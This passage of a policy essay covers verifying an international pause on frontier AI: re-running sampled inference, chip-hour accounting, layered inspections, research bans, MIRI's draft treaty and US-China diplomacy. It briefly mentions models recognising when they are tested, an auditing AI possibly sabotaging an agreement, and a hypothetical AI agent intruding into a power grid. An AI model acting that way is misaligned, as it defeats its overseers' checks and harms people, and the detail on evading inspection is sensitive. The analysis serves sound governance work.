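Step 7 has to allow some disagreement because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the type of chip and on what other requests the chip is handling. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, the same request to the same model produced 80 different answers in 1,000 attempts, even though the model always chose its top-ranked token. With a shared seed and token-by-token checking, more than 98% of tokens matched, which means fewer than 12 differences in a 600-token summary.

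Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a provider that secretly used a compressed model, one that stores each parameter in only four bits. A compressed model needs fewer chips, so during a pause an operator could serve the same customers and use the chips it saved for training. After 300 tokens, the method distinguished the compressed model from the one the provider claimed to run almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It added no overhead for the provider. A variant that compares the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens, but it requires the provider to send extra data and can't show that the model chose the words.

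These are the best measured results so far, but they come from models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier ones. The method was also less sensitive when the provider and the verifier used different chips. With a mix of Nvidia A100s and H200s, it had trouble detecting a slight increase in the randomness of the 30-billion-parameter model's output. A verification facility would therefore need the same kinds of chips as the sites it checks.

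Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the trusted facility, because they show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. But one system that Karvonen and colleagues describe needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the 600-token summary would take more than 18 days.

### How many samples are enough

If a fraction f of the operator's records are false and the inspectors check k of them at random, then

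chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that has falsified one record in a thousand, while 300 checks have only about a 26% chance. The same number of checks works for a site that handles a million requests a day and one that handles a billion. However, inspectors should probably weight the sample by computing time, because otherwise they could easily miss one enormous job among millions of small requests.

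Re-running the samples takes little compute. If each of the 3,200 samples contains 1,000 tokens and the model has a trillion parameters, all of them active, the checks need about 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which 32 H100s could do in less than ten minutes. The secure building and the storage are the expensive parts. Cankaya and colleagues assume about 200 bytes of packaging around each token sent to a customer, so a site that produces 100 million tokens a second would have to store about 1,700 terabytes a day before compression.

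False alarms could be a bigger problem than cost. Even if only one in 10,000 honest requests fails the test, there is a 27% chance of at least one failure in 3,200 checks. The rules should therefore require a second test with more tokens before anyone accuses a government of cheating.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of a hidden training run from leaving the building, but it doesn't stop the run itself. Re-running samples makes it hard to serve the new model to customers under the old one's name. The operator could still keep the new model inside and use it there. To rule this out, inspectors have to know what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

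### Accounting for the chip-hours

A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. The operator declares what it used them for, and the inspectors subtract the declared jobs from the total to find the hours left over. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, takes about 694,000 chip-hours on H100s at 40% of their peak speed. That is just under 1% of the month's chip-hours, so the inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of them to rule out such a run.

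Smaller sites are easier to account for. The same run would use about 10% of a month's computing at a site with 10,000 chips, and nearly all of it at one with 1,000. But an operator could spread the run over a year, which would cut its share at the largest site to 0.08%. Small gaps in the accounts of many sites could also add up. One per cent of the world's frontier AI chips is about 200,000, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks if they could work together. Slow links between sites would make that much harder, so inspectors should use both methods.

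It will be difficult to account for 99% of the time. Demand falls at night, chips break down, and an operator can exaggerate how long its permitted work took. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 report by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four colleagues, lists estimating the shortest time in which a given cluster could have done a declared job as an open research problem. Without that estimate, inspectors can't tell whether an operator ran the job inefficiently or exaggerated how long it took.

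The inspectors could require memory wipes, in which chips that are supposed to be idle overwrite everything they hold. A training run keeps its parameters in the chips' memory, so frequent wipes would ruin the run unless the operator had a copy of them elsewhere.

Some training will still be permitted, such as a hospital training a small image-recognition model. The operator can save copies of the parameters at regular intervals, and the trusted machines can repeat the training between two copies. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to fool these partial checks.

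### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combined these technical methods with older ones that rely on people. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and identified six layers of verification, each of which could in principle provide its own evidence that a state is complying.

| Layer | What it could catch | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A program or model that differs from the declared one | Both sides must trust the chip's suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing | Basic versions are common, but stronger ones need research |
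| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip | Needs research, though some versions would fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of samples | Computing time that the declared work doesn't explain | Needs trusted clusters and tamper-proof enclosures | Needs research, but would fit existing chips |
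| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation, including a secret data centre | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other or the records | Some people lie well | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Any violation, even without the other state's consent | Other countries can't easily check the evidence | States already do it |

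The layers are useful together because they fail for different reasons. A flaw in an American chip might let an operator forge the chip's reports, but it wouldn't change the readings of a separate power meter. Meters and taps detect nothing at a site inspectors don't know about, but an electrician who worked there could report it.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. If each participant has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people has an 87% chance of being exposed that year, and one with 20 people has an 18% chance. Replacing staff with AI agents would remove many potential whistleblowers.

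Baker and colleagues limited their report to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. 1,000 chips can finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in less than a month, so the six layers might not enforce a limit as low as MIRI's, even if they all worked as intended. Baker and colleagues also assume that somebody has already chosen the right rule. Even if inspectors can prove that a model used less than a given amount of compute, the model may still be unsafe.

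### How long the methods would take

Scher and Thiergart's report for MIRI is similar on most points but more pessimistic about some of the technology. They think the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research before they can be used. They call trusted facilities for re-running work "a tall order", while Baker and colleagues list building small clusters that both sides can secure among several challenges to overcome. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to deal with every problem they identified, but they too expect that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers make substantial progress.

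Neither report concludes that an agreement has to wait for better technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access, for example by visiting data centres, interviewing staff and watching the equipment. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and claims that such simple methods are enough. Inspectors would work beside company staff and use AI agents to search the company's files for possible violations. The article claims this would make a secret training run almost impossible to hide.

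That is probably right for a company that gives inspectors full access. But it is hard to imagine the United States letting Chinese officials use AI agents to search Anthropic's or OpenAI's files, or China agreeing to the reverse. More advanced technology mainly reduces how much each side has to reveal. A government can accept intrusive inspection much more easily at home, so the simple methods could be used first in a national pause.

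In testimony to Canada's parliament, published by openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger called for an immediate end to chip production because he considers it more robust than complicated technical verification. This would avoid most of the verification problem, but inspectors would still have to monitor the 20 million existing chips.

### Engineering under way in 2026

Very few people are building any of this. Tom Milton runs Amodo, a hardware company in Sheffield, England, that develops verification equipment. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, he estimated in August that about 15 engineers worldwide worked on it full-time, and that total spending on the technical research so far was below £15 million and perhaps as low as £5 million. He is asking the British government to invest in the field, so he has a reason to emphasise how small it is, but even £15 million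 would rent 100,000 chips for only about four days.

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and memory wipes, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Its account of the pilot gives no error rates, costs or measurements of how much the equipment slows the chips. Perrigo (2026) covered this work in TIME magazine in August, in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*.

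Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100s inside a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This is a good arrangement, because a verification method tested only by its inventors is of little use against a hostile state. Milton wants the UK AI Security Institute to test Amodo's pilot in a similar way, by trying to disguise training as inference.

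Cankaya and colleagues' gateway device is still a design. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as paying a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. It would have to process millions of data packets a second for each ordinary link at the edge of a data centre, with as little delay as possible. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, so the two governments wouldn't have to agree on who makes one.

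A rack is also much smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. The pilots could show whether the basic checks work, but not whether inspectors can watch every cable at a very large site or account for 99% of its computing time. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), therefore calls for more research and testing, and discusses how the two countries could develop methods both would trust.

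Ordinary customers might also want verification equipment, and their purchases could pay for some of its development. A buyer checking that they are getting the model they paid for needs much the same test as an inspector. Karvonen and colleagues note that some companies serving the Kimi K2 model produced noticeably different results from the original, and that a fault in Anthropic's own service went undetected for weeks.

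### Why research is harder to check than training

If researchers made training three times as efficient every year during a pause, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. MIRI's draft agreement would therefore also ban some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify such a ban and lists 28 possible mechanisms, but does not decide which research to ban.

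The experiments are often small. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100s or the equivalent, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s fit in a single server and could do that much computation in less than four days. MIRI's draft would require monitoring only for groups of more than 16, so such an experiment could legally run on unmonitored chips. Scher says he knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size.

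Ideas leave even less evidence, because researchers can discuss them in private or keep them in a notebook. It is also hard to say which ideas should be illegal. A method for training a medical model more cheaply might work equally well on a general-purpose one, and people may not realise this until years later.

Three things make the problem more manageable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. And most people obey the law, especially if breaking it could lose their employer its investors. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, although he calls this figure speculative.

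The growing use of AI for research could undo much of this. Someone with a capable model and enough hidden chips would no longer need rare experts. A copied model is also much harder to find than a researcher. But fewer people would object to close surveillance of AI agents than of scientists.

### What inspectors could do about research

Of Scher's 28 mechanisms, eight are for finding secret projects and 12 are for watching organisations that have declared themselves. Five check how declared chips are used, and the last three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

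Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the best ways to find secret projects. Governments could offer rewards, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who reports a state's secret project faces greater dangers than a whistleblower at a bank, so Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

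He prefers automated checks for declared organisations. An AI system could review a company's code and experiment records and report only specific findings, such as that a file contains a new training algorithm, without showing inspectors the rest. Both sides would have to trust that the system examined everything, that nobody could trick it, and that it wasn't trying to sabotage the agreement.

One of the most useful ways to detect banned research is to inspect the training runs that might apply it. A secret group may develop a better algorithm on eight chips, but it will probably want a large cluster to train a frontier model with it. If inspectors review the code of every training run on declared clusters, they can look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. These reviews won't detect the research if the group has a large hidden cluster of its own.

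Tests of new models could provide another clue, since a company that gets much better results from the same compute has probably improved its methods or data. Scher treats such a result only as a reason to investigate further, because researchers can't yet predict capability well from training inputs, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

The mechanisms differ greatly in how much they intrude:

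| Mechanism | How ready it is | Who loses privacy or freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Could start soon | Almost nobody |
| Signed statements from several employees that no forbidden research is under way | Could start soon | Employees, slightly, though they risk punishment for lying |
| Interviews with researchers | Could start soon | Researchers |
| Automated review of code | Similar tools exist, but proving that they examined everything is hard | Companies, and researchers whose files the system reads |
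| Monitoring software on work computers | Common in companies, but not under foreign inspectors | Researchers, all day |
| Review before publication | Governments already do this for some nuclear and patent information | Scientists and their readers |
| Screening of everything people ask AI models | Companies already screen for misuse, but proving it to inspectors is hard | Everyone who uses AI |

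### Privacy and scientific freedom

The last mechanism in the table, detecting AI-assisted research, would affect far more people than the others because a classifier would have to scan every prompt and answer on the monitored chips, including those of doctors, lawyers and journalists. Companies do similar screening now, but a treaty would make it compulsory and give foreign inspectors a stake in it. A government could then extend the search from forbidden research to political opinions just by changing what the classifier detects. Scher warns that bad actors could misuse his mechanisms for political repression and to suppress legitimate research.

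Scientists would bear most of the other burdens. Some mechanisms would require them to register their plans in advance, submit papers to inspectors, or work in secure rooms without their phones. Computer scientists often publish code as they write it, but review before publication would prevent this for any work close to the forbidden area. Such review would also probably face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where courts rarely let the government block publication. The restrictions could hinder safety researchers as much as anyone, because they study the same models with the same tools, even though a long pause is meant to give them time to make progress.

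Several proposals could limit the damage. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring only large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. An agreement could also restrict what inspectors learn. Amodo recommends that the parties agree in advance on a narrow set of claims to check, and keep the model's parameters, customer data and unrelated details of the data centre secret. Scher would have automated systems do most of the reading and involve a person only when they find something suspicious.

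Whether research restrictions are worth this much intrusion depends mainly on how long the pause lasts. In a six-month pause, better algorithms would probably add little to the danger, so inspectors could concentrate on large clusters and leave researchers alone. Over ten years, researchers could improve algorithms enough to make the compute limit almost meaningless. Supporters of the pause would then have to accept much closer surveillance of science, or keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers.

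## Drafting the treaty

Governments would have to decide how long a pause lasts and how closely inspectors watch scientists, and write those decisions into a treaty. The treaty must define what it forbids and who can change the limits. It needs deadlines for declaring chips, procedures for inspections and protection for secrets. It also has to cover what happens if a member cheats, a country stays out or leaves, or governments disagree about when to end the pause.

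The most detailed public draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, written for a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The drafters explain each article and describe their numbers as best guesses. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

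### What MIRI's draft forbids and permits

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with more than 10^22 FLOP, but within those limits | Needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
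| Keeping a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored building |
| Running existing models | Allowed on monitored chips |
| Research that makes general-purpose AI much stronger or cheaper to train | Banned or monitored |

The main limit is below what good open models needed in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what a new model could use. A lower limit applies to existing models because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, but the authorities can still try to prevent large improvements to them.

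The research rules would also cover training methods that work across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An office of the coalition would sort such research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "banned" work, which members could not fund, publish or teach. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

The permission to run existing models has become riskier since the drafters wrote it. They reasoned that using the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That no longer holds at Anthropic, where METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI. By the drafters' reasoning, a 2026 version would need an article on the use of models, which would probably be the hardest to verify.

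### Who decides

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement and act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the chip register, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. Its director could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

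Other countries could join the agreement but not vote on it. They could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and any amendments the Council adopted would bind these countries too. The drafters say this reflects who matters most in AI development, and that the Council could add members. Even so, countries such as India and France seem unlikely to accept limits that two other governments could rewrite.

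The rules on secrets also favour the United States and China. Inspectors may examine training code and data but may not take storage devices out of the building, and military sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. However, the technical body must pass everything it learns to both countries, unfiltered. A French company's trade secrets would be safe from its competitors in smaller countries, but perhaps not from American and Chinese intelligence agencies.

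### An imagined training run

Suppose a French company wants to train a general-purpose model with 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about ten days on 1,000 H100s.

Before the run starts, France reports it to the technical body, with the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors visit the data centre to check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Either group can refuse permission or demand changes. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. If the company tripled the training data to 6 trillion tokens, the run would take 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP and would be illegal.

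The example also shows two gaps in the draft. First, the draft limits each run but has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Eleven runs of just under 10^22 FLOP on an existing frontier model would together exceed the 10^23 limit, and none would need approval. Second, the definition of a training run covers only the computing that adjusts a model's parameters. The French company could have a much stronger existing model write its training data, and the computing used to write it wouldn't count. The list of approved techniques could exclude this practice, but an explicit rule in the text would be safer.

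### An imagined hidden cluster

Members must declare their chips and move them into monitored buildings within 120 days after the agreement takes effect. They must then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Suppose that on day 150 an electrician reports an undeclared group of 400 H100s in a warehouse. The group is 25 times the permitted size and could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 72 days.

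The procedure works fairly well if the warehouse is in a smaller member country. Any member can ask for a "challenge inspection", and if the United States and China both agree, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials can watch the building and search vehicles that leave it, which matters because 400 chips fit in a lorry. The electrician and his family can claim asylum in another member country. If the inspectors confirm the report, the Council can demand more monitoring, take the chips away or call for sanctions.

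A member could instead begin with a formal complaint, which gives the accused country 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. This is a sensible way to clear up a misunderstanding, but it would give a country that is cheating most of a week to empty the suspected site.

If the warehouse is in China or the United States, that country can veto the inspection, because inspections need the Council's consensus. It can also block a finding that it broke the agreement. The drafters modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and the accused country has no vote.

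Scher and colleagues rely on national intelligence here. Each of the two powers would run its own verification effort, and members would promise not to hide things from each other's satellites. This intelligence might reveal the cluster, but it wouldn't get inspectors into the building. Copying the chemical weapons rule would help more. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would prevent the worst harassment.

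### The order of implementation

The draft's appendices describe a hypothetical path to the agreement in six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs.
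3. They negotiate binding limits and test the methods for checking them. Other countries begin to join.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects on jobs and the balance of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence with those safeguards.

The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened. Moving from the third stage to the fourth is much harder, and the draft gives little detail on that step. None of its fifteen articles settles how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. A demanding requirement can delay a treaty for decades. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests still isn't in force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries. For AI, ratification by the United States and China could be enough to start.

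A long wait would also give every developer a reason to finish its largest possible training run before the deadline, because models that exist before the agreement stay legal to use. Chip owners could use the same months to hide their chips. The two governments could prevent much of this by freezing large training runs on the day they sign.

Once the agreement is in force, members could consolidate chips in stages, starting with the largest sites. The drafters suggest that sites with more than 100,000 H100s might have ten days, and those with more than 10,000 another 30. This would suit inspectors, who can find large sites first, but it would give owners of small clusters more time to hide them.

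### Other designs

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar cap on training compute but differs on almost everything else. He focuses mainly on how such an agreement should end.

| | MIRI's draft | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | NATO countries and China |
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
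| Who sets the conditions for resuming | The Council, by consensus | A new organisation proposes them and the members must agree |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months, during which the country gives up its AI chips | 4 months |
| Pressure to comply | Sanctions, then sabotage or military action as a last resort | Mainly reputation, perhaps sanctions |

Finke's version requires much less of governments, so it would be easier to sign but also easier to break, since a country that expects a decisive advantage from AI won't worry much about its reputation.

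Other proposals change what the agreement controls. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that restraint is the rational choice for each country. Their *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that rules can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Rules on deployment could cover the use of existing models, where MIRI's draft is weakest.

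In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) calls for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other. Such a pact would be a conditional pause. Scher and colleagues reject waiting for warning signs because they think nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous.

### A limit that loses force

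If training kept becoming three times as efficient every year, the past rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after five years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, which is above the threshold in California's law. To offset those gains, the Council would have to lower the limit from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, an amount 16 H100s could perform in a week. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

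The drafters rely mainly on the research ban to slow gains in training efficiency. If the ban held those gains to 10% a year, training would be only 1.6 times as efficient after five years. The technical body would also test new models to see whether capability was gradually rising, and its director could lower the limit immediately. But a government that benefited from the new methods could let that change lapse after 30 days.

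Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's compute used to improve capabilities, as the AI Futures Project also suggests. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. Companies would log every job and its chip-hours. Dean and Larsen think additional audits could keep the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. Nobody would have to lower the limit whenever someone found a better algorithm. But companies could still use that algorithm to make more progress with the permitted 20%, so the rule suits pacing better than a halt.

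### A limit that catches ordinary research

Lower limits affect more people who have no interest in superintelligence. The drafters set the limit at 16 H100s because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than hobbyists spend. But their examples of clusters that must be declared include three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building, which three university departments could own without ever having worked together. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also be over the limit.

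Scher and colleagues reply that the owners would still own their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Most small experiments would need no approval, and the technical body could make exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests. The answer seems reasonable for hardware, though moving thousands of university servers would be slow and expensive.

It doesn't help with the ban on ideas. A student who found a much more efficient way to train models on one chip would have to report it through a secure channel and otherwise keep it secret. The drafters think restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the compute limit meaningful. Officials would update the boundaries as the science changed and answer researchers' questions about borderline cases. Scientists would therefore depend on their interpretations, and many would probably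 avoid the whole area to be safe.

### Lifting the limits

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date. Its commentary suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of success in safety research, strong controls on misuse and a single monitored project to develop advanced AI, but the articles include none of them. In practice, the limits would loosen only if the United States and China both agreed, so either could keep them in place indefinitely.

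The drafters regard each power's ability to block resumption as protection against short-term pressure, but it is also a way to bargain. For example, China could refuse to let development resume until the United States lifted its export controls, even if every safety problem had been solved. A country blocked in this way might eventually leave the treaty, which would be worse than an orderly end to the pause.

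Finke would give the members five years to agree on conditions for resuming. If they failed, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Delay would then favor those who want to resume, and companies could stockpile data and prepare large runs for the expiry date. Continuing the pause by default would also favor one side, so the choice of default depends on whether one fears a permanent halt or a premature restart more. The earlier treaties Finke surveyed do not help with this, because none specifies what achievement would end it.

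Conditions based on tests can also fail. Finke describes an AI system whose makers paid people to try to get harmful output from it. In about 3,000 hours, nobody succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the makers opened the challenge to everyone, several people did so within five days. A treaty that required only the first kind of test would have let development resume. If the treaty counted accidents instead, anyone who wanted to prolong the pause would be tempted to cause some.

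Finke also considers a council of experts. Governments might not accept its verdict, because they could differ from the experts in how they weigh problems such as unemployment against the risk of losing control. He therefore wants the treaty's members to approve the conditions themselves.

### Leaving the agreement

Both designs let a country leave when extraordinary events threaten its interests, but they protect different parties. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up and starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so he sets a four-month notice period so that members can avoid falling behind.

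Scher and colleagues want to protect the countries that stay in the treaty when another leaves. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face action if it tried to build superintelligence.

These terms are so severe that a determined country would probably ignore them. The drafters point out that North Korea left the nuclear treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger alternatives, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, but leave them out of the text. The withdrawal clause would mainly define when the remaining members were entitled to act.

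### Countries outside the agreement

Members would not normally sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to join. Those countries could still rent computing power in monitored data centres, unless members decided to stop that too. The drafters expect access to chips and pressure from the United States and China to persuade nearly every country to join.

If this failed and a country seemed to be building superintelligence, a member could take "Protective Actions". It would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the project's computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. The action must be proportionate and stop when the threat ends. The member must publish its reasons, and other members promise not to retaliate.

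A member can attack without asking the Council, which only reviews the attack afterwards. The member needs "credible evidence", but each government judges for itself whether it has any. The definitions also make an attack easier to justify, because any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose. If the hidden cluster in the warehouse had trained a large model for a bank, the project would still count as a threat to humanity.

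The legal basis for a strike is also weaker than the draft suggests. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers reject its use against a threat that is not imminent. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of countries that never signed it, so members might accept a strike as lawful while the target treated it as the start of a war. If the target had nuclear weapons, the strike could itself cause a catastrophe.

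Scher and colleagues answer that governments would consider such attacks anyway if they believed superintelligence could kill everyone. They think a clear public threat would deter better than a vague one, and that written limits would discourage abuse. Their argument is persuasive for a small country with one large data centre, but much less so for Russia. Requiring the Council to approve military action in advance would lower the risk of war, but it would also let the United States or China veto action against a friendly country. The drafters accept the greater risk of war to avoid such vetoes.

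### What early drafting can settle

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text, explains that many people, including members of both houses of Congress, had asked its drafters for concrete proposals. The drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law, and they expect governments to split the contents among several treaties.

A draft is useful even if no government adopts it. People can test its definitions on awkward cases and fix problems such as the missing rule on successive training runs. Engineers can see which requirements would affect them, such as the rule that members register every cluster within 120 days. In a crisis, governments could edit the draft instead of starting from nothing.

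Careful wording can't settle what each side gets. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, notes that the leader, in turn, has little reason to accept monitoring if a large lead brings a lasting, decisive advantage. A treaty that froze current capabilities would disappoint China, while one that let China catch up might never pass the US Senate, where a treaty needs two thirds of the votes.

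Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose such agreements altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They stress that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is also why the two countries are investing so much in it.

Inspectors would have to monitor Taiwan's chip factories, but China regards the island as its own territory and would object to a text that treated it as a state. The drafters suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. That would settle who signs, but China and the United States would still have to agree on whose inspectors enter the factories and what happens to the chips if there is a war over the island.

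## US-China diplomacy before any treaty

The United States and China would probably need years to settle questions like who inspects Taiwan's factories. So far they have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but they have not agreed to limit training. Diplomats can still prepare for a pause before either government accepts a limit. Presidents Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

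### A large lead in chips and a small one in models

Most plans for an international pause start with the United States and China because no other country has both the chips and the developers to continue AI development alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at about ten times China's, and growing faster. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

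The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public American models. That figure is probably too low because it leaves out models that American companies have not released. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind.

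China has about a tenth of America's computing power. If its stock doubled every nine months, as the world's does, it would reach the present American level in about 30 months. Chinese models trail American ones by much less than that. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and supports export controls, says those developers have world-class researchers and stay close partly by exploiting loopholes in the controls.

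Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead in models, which could mean three months or eight, depending on which estimate a president believes. *America First*, a blog essay, asks whether the United States could pace AI alone, since no other country can produce a frontier model. It could for a while, but if the AI Futures Project is right that China would catch up about a year after American companies stopped, a longer pause would need China's agreement.

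### What the two governments can settle first

The two governments could start by agreeing on vocabulary. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas MIRI's draft treaty uses "superintelligence" for systems far smarter than people. A promise to restrict superintelligence could therefore cover every chatbot or only systems that don't exist yet. The Chinese word *anquan* is also ambiguous, because it means both "safety" and "security". An American who proposes talks on AI safety may be thinking of models that escape control, while a Chinese official may take the subject to include censorship and foreign spying.

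Incident warnings need specific information as well as a telephone line. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese electricity network. Chinese engineers who found the intrusion would see an attack from American servers. A useful message would name the systems the agent reached, give the time the company stopped it, and state that nobody ordered the attack. Chinese officials couldn't verify the last point, but they would find it easier to believe if the message included the agent's logs and arrived before they discovered the intrusion.

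For that to happen, the company has to tell its own government within hours, and no American law clearly requires this. Someone in Beijing also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments should therefore name the officials on duty, agree on what those officials may say without asking permission, and send regular test messages, as Washington and Moscow have done on their hotline since 1963.

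Choosing the officials could be difficult. The diplomat who delivers a message may not understand a training log, and an engineer who does may have no authority to discuss it with a foreign government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that talks on AI safety are vulnerable to suspicions about intent, access and relative advantage.

Sharing tests of AI models is less risky for governments than sharing the models themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, suggests that the US and China exchange methods for testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. The sensitive exchanges would take place in the official dialogue, and the rest in "Track II" talks between experts outside government. IFP wants the official dialogue to also produce joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities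 and to prepare for verifying them.

They could also find out which inspections each side would tolerate. China might accept a power meter it helped design but refuse an American network tap. The United States might allow visits to a commercial data centre but not to one with military customers. Engineers could then stop working on methods one government is certain to reject.

### Washington in September

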